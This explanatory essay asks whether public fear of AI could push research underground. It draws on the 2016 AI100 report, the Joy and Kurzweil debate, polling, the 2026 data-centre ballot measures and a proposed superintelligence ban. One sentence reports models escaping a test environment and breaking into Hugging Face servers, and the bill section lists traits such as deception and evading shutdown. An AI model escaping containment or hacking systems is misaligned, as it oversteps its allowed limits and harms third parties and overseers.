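# Public opposition to AI research and the risk of driving it underground

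## The warning that fear could drive AI research underground

Many people object to research on artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them want governments to restrict it. One long-standing reply is that restriction would backfire, because the work would continue out of sight and with less care. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* gave that reply in September 2016. An expert panel wrote the report for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University programme that recruits a new panel every five years to assess the field. AI100 grew out of a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose questions about the long-term future proved too large for a single study. Eric Horvitz, who had assembled that earlier panel, proposed a century-long programme, and Stanford accepted it in 2014.

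Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the seventeen-member 2016 panel. Most members worked in AI, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo were also members. The warning therefore came mostly from people with a professional interest in AI research going ahead, which is a reason to ask for the evidence, though the warning may still be right. The panel considered only life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military applications. That omission matters because armed forces are among the likelier places for unannounced AI work.

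Near the end of its executive summary, the panel warned that if society met AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the result would be "missteps that slow AI's development or drive it underground", and work on making AI safe and reliable would suffer. In the same summary, the panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". In its overview it went further, saying that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Together, these passages imply that public fear is mainly a misunderstanding about a fictional danger and can therefore only do harm.

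Later panels in the same series have been less sure of that. Michael Littman, who chaired the 2021 panel, saw public conversation moving from excitement to concern, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, concluded that risks once seen as "pure science fiction" are now emerging and that the public has had little say in how companies develop AI. The 2016 warning may still hold, because well-founded fear could also push research into hiding, but calming people down is no longer an obvious remedy.

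The 2016 panel's summary gives no case, figure or citation to support the warning, and its policy section discusses regulation at length but not research going into hiding. The panel's consensus was that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ across domains. It preferred separate rules for separate industries. In the closing pages, AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, the panel worried that scare-mongering could feed opposition to useful technologies. It also called regulation counterproductive if it stifles innovation or moves it to other jurisdictions, though moving research abroad is different from hiding it.

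The one study that the panel discusses in those pages is about privacy law. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (who sat on AI100's standing committee) compared how companies in the United States and four European countries protect personal data. Strict and detailed rules in countries such as Spain and France produced a "compliance mentality", in which firms did little beyond what was needed to avoid fines. In the United States and Germany, vaguer goals combined with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement led firms to hire privacy staff and take privacy seriously. The finding favours rules that force disclosure, but it offers no evidence on whether public fear drives research underground.

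The panel did document one obstacle to safety research, which had little to do with fear. Two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, left it unclear whether academics and journalists could legally reverse-engineer a company's AI system to examine it. The panel wanted that obstacle removed.

### Joy, Kurzweil and Chalmers

The idea is older than AI100. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, which he took to include machines with human-level intelligence. Joy (2000) argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so the harm from one accident or malicious act might spread without limit. He rejected defensive shields and escape into space as solutions and instead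 proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the technologies that are too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. By his account, the United States saw that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy, so it was safer not to pursue them. He recognized that some might cheat, and he called verification, or checking that others are keeping to agreed rules, "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He wrote that it gets harder the more the forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. Nuclear weapons had been fairly easy to monitor because military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. Verification for commercial technologies would require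 inspection on a scale nobody had tried, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets, and scientists willing to blow the whistle on their colleagues.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October. He shared many of Joy's fears and said he had helped to inspire some of them, but he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that giving up whole fields would push them "underground where development would continue unimpeded by ethics or regulation", and leave the expertise to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. He argued that nanotechnology consisted of many separate projects with different goals, so there was no single effort to stop. He also argued that so much money was at stake that abstaining would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation. He gave no example of a field that had gone underground.

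Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained relinquishment." He endorsed a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build physical things able to replicate themselves in a natural environment, and he also wanted regulation and police surveillance. His warning therefore applies only to broad bans. The Stanford panel set no such limit in its 2016 warning, in which a fearful attitude is enough to drive research underground. Max More, a founder of the futurist Extropy Institute, answered Joy more bluntly in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, where he dismissed Joy's demand for global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic.

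A decade later, in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined the argument that human-level AI would soon lead to AI above human level, and from there to superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, including disinclination, where people do not want to create advanced AI, and active prevention, where someone stops them by legal, financial or military means.

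Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but held it "far from obvious" that there would be any defeaters at all. He wrote that active prevention was entirely possible, but that it was "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". In a footnote, he described discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of human-level or more powerful AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention at home would only raise the odds that a foreign power created it first. Chalmers added that an arms race might follow, because the government would see Chinese AI as far more dangerous than its own.

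This is weak evidence because it comes from one informal discussion among people whose job is to think about foreign rivals. It also concerns whether a government would *try* to stop AI, not whether people would evade a ban.

Chalmers's distinction between disinclination and active prevention helps clarify when the warning applies. If the people able to build advanced AI no longer wanted to, nobody would be left to go underground. The warning applies when much of the public doesn't want advanced AI built but the people able to build it still do, so that stopping them requires active prevention.

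### Three grades of underground development

Kurzweil was thinking of terrorists, the West Point cadets of a rival state. The Stanford panel worried about innovation moving abroad. The word "underground" stretches over all of these, and it helps to pull them apart. Underground development is AI research or development that someone deliberately conceals from the public or from those who would oversee it. It comes in three grades:

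- Undisclosed work is legal work that an organisation does not reveal, such as a model that only its own staff use.
- Relocated work has moved to a place where the restriction does not apply. It may be open or secret there. When it is open, it is underground only in the loose sense that the original overseers can no longer reach it.
- Covert work breaks a law or an agreement, and the people doing it hide it for that reason.

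Developers may keep AI research undisclosed even without public hostility. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that developers rarely share their training code, which limits what outsiders can test. It also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. No general ban on AI research was pushing them to disclose less. Unreleased models can still affect people outside the company. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models.

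### What it takes to train a frontier model

How easily anyone could do research in secret depends on what the research requires. Joy and Kurzweil were thinking of technologies that a small laboratory might one day make. For now, building the most capable AI requires much larger facilities.

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the model does well on a large set of example data. The total calculation this takes is the training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time, takes so many operations that a single chip would need thousands of years. Developers therefore divide the job among many thousands of AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers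 of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is a common one, and analysts often state computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

The chips have to exchange results constantly during a run, so developers normally keep them close together on very fast connections. The chips also draw a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Developers therefore house them in data centres, which are buildings or campuses with the power supply, cooling and cabling to run them as one machine.

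Computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. At that rate it multiplies about 36-fold in three years. Almost all of this computing power depends on chips from a single foundry in Taiwan, and industry produces over 90% of notable models. Training Grok 4 emitted roughly 72,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what 17,000 cars emit in a year, as Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) reports from the same survey. AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, enough for New York State at peak demand, though that capacity is used to run models for users as well as to train them.

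AI research doesn't always require large training runs. A researcher can work out a better training method on paper and try it on a small model, and running a copy of a finished model takes far less equipment than training it did. A ban on ideas would therefore be easier to evade in secret than a ban on large training runs.

### The chain of claims

The 2016 warning contains four claims in one sentence: unease about AI leads to restriction, restricted work continues elsewhere, the people doing it conceal it, and concealment weakens safety. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

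1. *From unease to restriction.* People can dislike a technology for years without any law coming of it. Unease may even sap the will to act: Infobae mentions an experiment, cited by the 2026 AI100 panel, in which people who heard that AI replaces jobs took less part in politics. Restriction can also arrive without fear. The 2016 panel itself pointed out that self-driving cars would cost cities their income from speeding and parking tickets, and that governments trying to balance their budgets might pass laws to slow AI down.
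2. *From restriction to continuation elsewhere.* Some work just stops. Joy's case for relinquishment rests on the hope that a country can drop a line of weapons research and be better off for it. Kurzweil's reply is strongest where many small projects chase the same prize. Frontier training has the prize, but only a few organisations can afford to chase it.
3. *From continuation to concealment.* A laboratory that moves to a permissive country can put its name on the door. The foreign power in the West Point discussion had no American law to hide from either, although it might keep its work secret for military reasons.
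4. *From concealment to weaker safety.* Kurzweil's phrase about development "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" assumes that ethics and regulation do impede the open kind. Where they hardly do, hiding removes little protection. People working in secret also have their own reasons to want a system they can control. Against that, outside researchers cannot find faults in a model they have never heard of, and this seems the most solid part of the claim.

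If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all four happening is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The 70% is invented, and the real chances surely vary with the kind of restriction. A harsh criminal ban may stop more work than a mild rule, but also give those who continue a stronger reason to hide. The calculation only shows that a story can sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. An unlikely outcome may still be worth worrying about if one hidden project could do enough damage. But a ban that sends one project into hiding may also end ten others, and present-day disputes over the warning are largely about how to weigh these two effects.

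The panel warned that fear might either slow AI's development or drive it underground, and that safety work would suffer in both cases. The warning about slowing assumes that safety research would slow at least as much as research on making AI more powerful. If safety research kept its pace while the rest slowed, researchers would have more time to understand each new system before the next one arrived. The panel did not compare the two rates.

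## What the public objects to and how strongly

People can object to at least four different things about AI. They may dislike a particular use of it, such as a program that decides insurance claims. They may expect it to take jobs. They may not want a data centre near their home. Or they may not want anyone to build more capable systems, which is the only one of the four that is an objection to research itself. The 2016 panel treated public "fear and suspicion" of AI as a single attitude. Polls often mix the four objections, and one of the longest-running poll questions is about use.

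### Unease in general

The Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Of the 3,488 US adults it surveyed on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned in each year, as reported in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026).

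| Year | All US adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Nearly all the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time of ChatGPT's public release. The national figure has barely changed since, because growing concern among Democrats has offset falling concern among Republicans.

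The trend depends on the question asked. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, so it is hard to say that opposition has been growing steadily. Many people who worry about AI also use it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users are worried about AI.

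AI experts are much more positive about AI than the public. Pew put its question to about 1,000 of them in 2024, and *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Experts know the technology better, but many of them also make their living from it, so the gap alone doesn't show who is right.

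Andrew Ng, who leads the online school DeepLearning.AI, blames some of the public's distrust on hype about AI's dangers, much of it from AI companies themselves. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he warns that populist anger could produce laws that hamper AI development, a worry close to the 2016 panel's. He also cites figures from the publicity firm Edelman, which found that 49% of people in the United States reject the growing use of AI and 17% embrace it, while in China 10% reject it and 54% embrace it. People in China may be less willing to tell a pollster that they dislike a technology their government promotes, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the figures are roughly right, public pressure for restriction is much weaker in China, the country Americans most often name as their rival, than in the United States.

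### Uses, jobs and data centres

Objections to the use of AI depend heavily on the task. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 60% of US adults are uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks like diagnoses and treatments, while 30% are comfortable. People are more open to AI that translates for patients, and they generally want a human to review its work. Someone can hold these views and still want researchers to build better medical AI.

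The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% expect a negative one. Medical research was the only one of the thirteen areas of life in the survey where optimists outnumbered pessimists. Answers were most negative about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expect a negative effect.

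People worry about job losses more than most other effects of AI. Pew found that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expect the same within ten. Far fewer fear for their own work. Annenberg found that 29% were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, 41% were not, and the other 30% were not working. This objection applies to research only indirectly, because employers can replace people with existing models.

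The third objection has grown fastest. Annenberg asked people whether they would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area". Opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to about 40%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. If people opposed data centres mainly because they opposed AI, both figures should have risen.

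Only 29% of frequent AI users expected AI to be bad for the country, against 54% of people who never used it. Yet 60% of frequent users opposed new data centres in their area, close to the 64% of non-users.

### Slowing, pausing or stopping development

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in the autumn, 64% chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People who want very different policies could choose "too fast", from a parent who thinks schools adopted chatbots too hastily to someone who wants every frontier laboratory closed.

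In a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults for CBS News on 16–18 September 2026, very few thought AI development should stop completely, and more wanted to slow it down (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. It is hard to do both unless China slows down too or the American lead is large enough that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead.

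Support for a pause depends a good deal on how the pollster describes it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* is useful to compare with a poll that the London firm Public First ran for POLITICO. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the POLITICO poll's American results, and Dima's *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (2026) gives its answer options.

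| | Verasight | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 13–15 September 2026 |
| US adults | 1,509 | 2,064 |
| The pause | Temporary, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | On further development, because AI is advanced enough already and a pause would reduce risks |
| The alternative | Oppose the pause | Continue development to gain significant benefits |
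| For a pause | 67% | 48% |
| Against | 16% | 31% |
| Unsure | 17% | 22% |

Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, gave it an end point and didn't mention what they would lose from it. Public First named the benefits of not pausing. In Public First's poll, support was 19 points lower and opposition was nearly twice as high. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two firms may survey different kinds of people.

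The passing of a year probably doesn't explain the difference either. Gallup's figures suggest that Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026. Public First also ran its poll while warnings from current and former staff of the AI company Anthropic were in the news, which should have raised support for a pause. Supporters of a pause outnumber opponents whether or not people are reminded of the benefits of continuing. A fair guess is that about half of Americans favour a pause with that reminder and about two-thirds without it.

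The same is true outside the United States. Public First put its question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, and in all six, more people chose the pause than chose to continue, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Dima reports that support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with France, Spain and Canada in between.

Mentioning China doesn't reliably reduce support for caution. In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people will tell a pollster they oppose being careful. When Public First made it clearer that caution could let other countries get ahead, nearly half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States should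 not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks, IrtaFax reports.

A poll's sponsor has some influence too, mostly through the choice of questions. In a poll of 2,000 adults commissioned by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 76% said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). The question mentions no downside, and the item listed just before it asks whether AI could help people build biological or nuclear weapons or blackmail users. When Rutgers University researchers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation. That is 17 points lower, but the questions ask for different things, and none of the polls cited here tested the same question under two sponsors' names, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference is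 due to the sponsor.

Fear of extinction is probably one reason people want a pause, but other fears are more common. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on an October 2026 poll, conducted with the Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos, about the risks of AI's growth. It found that 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk to many jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction. In 2021 an expert panel thought the public was moving on from "robot overlord fears" to worries about discrimination, inequality and lost work, according to AI100's *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*. By 2026 a third of Americans held a version of the older fear, and most of them presumably held the newer ones too.

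### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without weighing it against other issues, but when they vote they have to consider all of them at once. In 2026 other worries came first. Inflation was the top personal concern in Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), named by 45% of voters. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters' top concerns on election day were the economy, the price of petrol, corruption and the state of democracy.

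AI looks more important when pollsters ask about it by itself. In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, so the combined 56% doesn't show that this one decided many votes. It is also unclear what question they were answering. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* says the figure covers both AI and data centres. If NBC asked about the two together, a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer.

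### The midterm elections of November 2026

Part of this unease came to a vote in the elections of 3 November, when towns, cities and counties in ten states held ballot measures on data centres. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts 41 measures, while two trackers in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* count 45 and 46. By most accounts the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters in that town of under a thousand people declined to require public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

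The data centre measures that day were local, and no state banned data centres, despite the New Republic's headline. The measures ranged from permanent bans to temporary moratoriums and limits on size or energy use. At least six places voted for outright bans. Engadget reports that two of them, the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, approved theirs with 76% and 77% of the vote.

The measures passed by huge margins, but few people voted on them. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on local moratoriums, 77% of them for restriction. That is about 205,000 votes for restriction, in a country where around a hundred million people vote in a midterm election. These voters also lived in places where the question had reached the ballot, often because opponents had organised. More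 than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Even so, these places don't seem to have been unusual, since 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

Candidates who campaigned against data centres also did well. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that in Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. In Texas the Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on data centre construction and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans.

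It is difficult to say how much the issue helped them, because a list of winners leaves out candidates who made the same promise and lost, and Democrats did well overall that night. The Texas race is also hard to interpret, because Abbott had already announced a halt to new data centre permits, which Hinojosa complained existed "in name only". Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, called for a moratorium herself and won re-election. Because candidates in both parties were moving the same way, voters in some races had little choice on the issue.

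Observers explained the vote in different ways. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, whose institute polled the state in October, told FOX 2 Detroit that Ohioans in cities, suburbs and farming areas worried about electricity bills and strain on the grid. Mother Jones places the vote in a longer struggle over who has to live beside polluting industry, and traces much of the present fight to Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, that challenged a facility of Elon Musk's xAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented a fear of "being replaced by AI" as well as concern about energy prices. Most of these explanations match what the people offering them already worked on, which is a reason to treat them all with caution.

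David Krueger (2026) goes furthest in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, arguing that voters "want a pause on AI development itself" and that Congress should give them one. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who researches responsible AI and founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns on AI's risks. He cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause. He adds that most would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts, including 70% of Democrats.

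Krueger's claim that more Americans want a pause than oppose one is well supported, since it holds in both of the polls compared above. Krueger's claim that voters expressed this wish on 3 November is much more doubtful. The ballot measures dealt with buildings, water and power, and none of the accounts describes one about training AI models. Annenberg's surveys also suggest that people can turn against data centres without changing their minds about AI. In a March Gallup poll that Slade and colleagues cite, 72% gave environmental or quality-of-life concerns.

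One finding does support Krueger. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country, according to ABC News, and people who minded only the noise and the view would accept them elsewhere. But a distant data centre can still raise electricity prices, so the opposition could also be about bills.

What people object to affects how long their opposition will last. Someone who objects to higher bills might accept a data centre if its owner paid for its power, but someone who doesn't want the next model built would still object. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump has already persuaded technology companies to promise to pay, in what he calls the "ratepayer protection pledge".

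## How public unease slows or redirects AI research

Public unease can slow AI research by leading legislators to pass laws against it, local governments to block new data centres, companies to hold back their models, and researchers to avoid topics that attract attacks. Laws are the bluntest of these responses, but in the United States they have so far had the least effect.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

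Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later. Both versions were referred to committee and did not advance further.

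The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers superintelligence, which the sponsors define as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate). It also covers systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund such a system.

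The pause would apply to AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. It would last until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. Until then, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (briefly train further for a particular purpose) a covered system, and developers could not deploy any they had not yet released.

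An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so 10²⁵ operations would take one chip about 800 years, or 10,000 chips about a month. A university group with a few dozen chips could not train a model that large, but it might well want to modify one. Some safety researchers fine-tune a large model to see whether its bad behaviour goes away, and the pause would stop that work unless the bill makes an exception. This is one way the 2016 panel could be right that restriction harms safety research, even if no research goes underground.

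When the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that this applies to company decision-makers and to people not affiliated with a company. HK01 reports that other employees would be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets. These penalties would give most company staff a strong reason to stop prohibited work, but anyone who continued would have an equally strong reason to hide it.

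Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing products arguably fit that description.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, objected on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and said the country certainly needed an AI agency, but he opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. The bill's later text does little to address these objections. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, but the American ban would take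 effect without them, and lifting it would require another act of Congress.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises a different objection, that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by the sponsors' own account. The sponsors' release partly supports this. It describes current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are close to items on the list of precursor characteristics. But the release also says the department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it.

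The ban on ownership makes the breadth of the definition matter more. Anyone can download some capable models and run them on their own equipment. If one of those models had a precursor characteristic, thousands of people could be breaking the law without having done any research, and the government would have to find them among everyone else who uses AI.

A safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill under their own names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The engineer, Swante Scholz, said he was not speaking for his employer and called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. His support would be hard to attribute to a misunderstanding about science fiction, which is roughly how the 2016 panel explained public fear.

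The bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress, and it still faces them after the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to start again in January. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If he vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Supporters would fall short even with every Democrat, and many Democrats have not endorsed a ban.

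Milder proposals have better prospects. In July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors, Lau and colleagues report. Disclosure rules would reveal hidden work, much as the transparency requirements in Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy study did.

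Congress had enacted very little AI legislation by the summer of 2026. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* lists one AI law from the current Congress, against sharing deepfakes and "revenge porn". Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary vetting scheme for advanced models. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted to prevent superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like his very rarely become law.

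In the United States, public unease has mostly not led to restrictions at the national level. About half of Americans or more tell pollsters they want a pause, but no federal law has imposed one.

### What American courts would allow

Some AI research would be harder for Congress to restrict because it is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies that Congress might adopt. In one, developers would need a government licence to train or release AI models. In the other, the government would classify AI research, making it an offence to publish certain findings, as it is for nuclear weapons designs.

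Licensing would probably survive a court challenge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the parameters that training produces. Even if a court protected models, it would probably allow licensing as an administrative measure, so long as applicants had fair procedures. The practical problems are harder. Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts do not let agencies claim such broad powers on their own, and agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

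Classifying research would be much harder to defend because it would be a classic prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A government worried about superintelligence would have trouble showing that one paper on a better training method met this test, since the harm would depend on what many other people later did with the paper.

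The closest precedent is a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project, and federal rules on arms exports required a licence for it. Bernstein argued that the rules stopped him from teaching or publishing the algorithm, and in 1996 a federal district court agreed that the software was speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court and binds no other court, so the question is still open. Bernstein was also sharing ideas with other researchers, and a company that trains a model on 100,000 chips would have a much weaker claim to be doing the same.

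Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. This gives him some interest in finding restrictions lawful, so the paper's doubts about classification are more convincing than its confidence about licensing. If both judgements are right, an American restriction would apply mainly to large training runs and the release of models, while researchers could still publish ideas for better methods. That should give them less reason to hide their work, because ideas are the part of AI research easiest to pursue in secret. It would also allow research that could lead to more capable systems.

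### Refusing the buildings

Local opposition has had more legal effect than anything in Congress. Towns and counties cannot ban a training method, but they can refuse to allow the building where a company would use it, and many did so on 3 November. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts about 33 restrictive measures that passed. In August, the governor of Texas announced a pause on approvals, which does not affect sites that are already approved.

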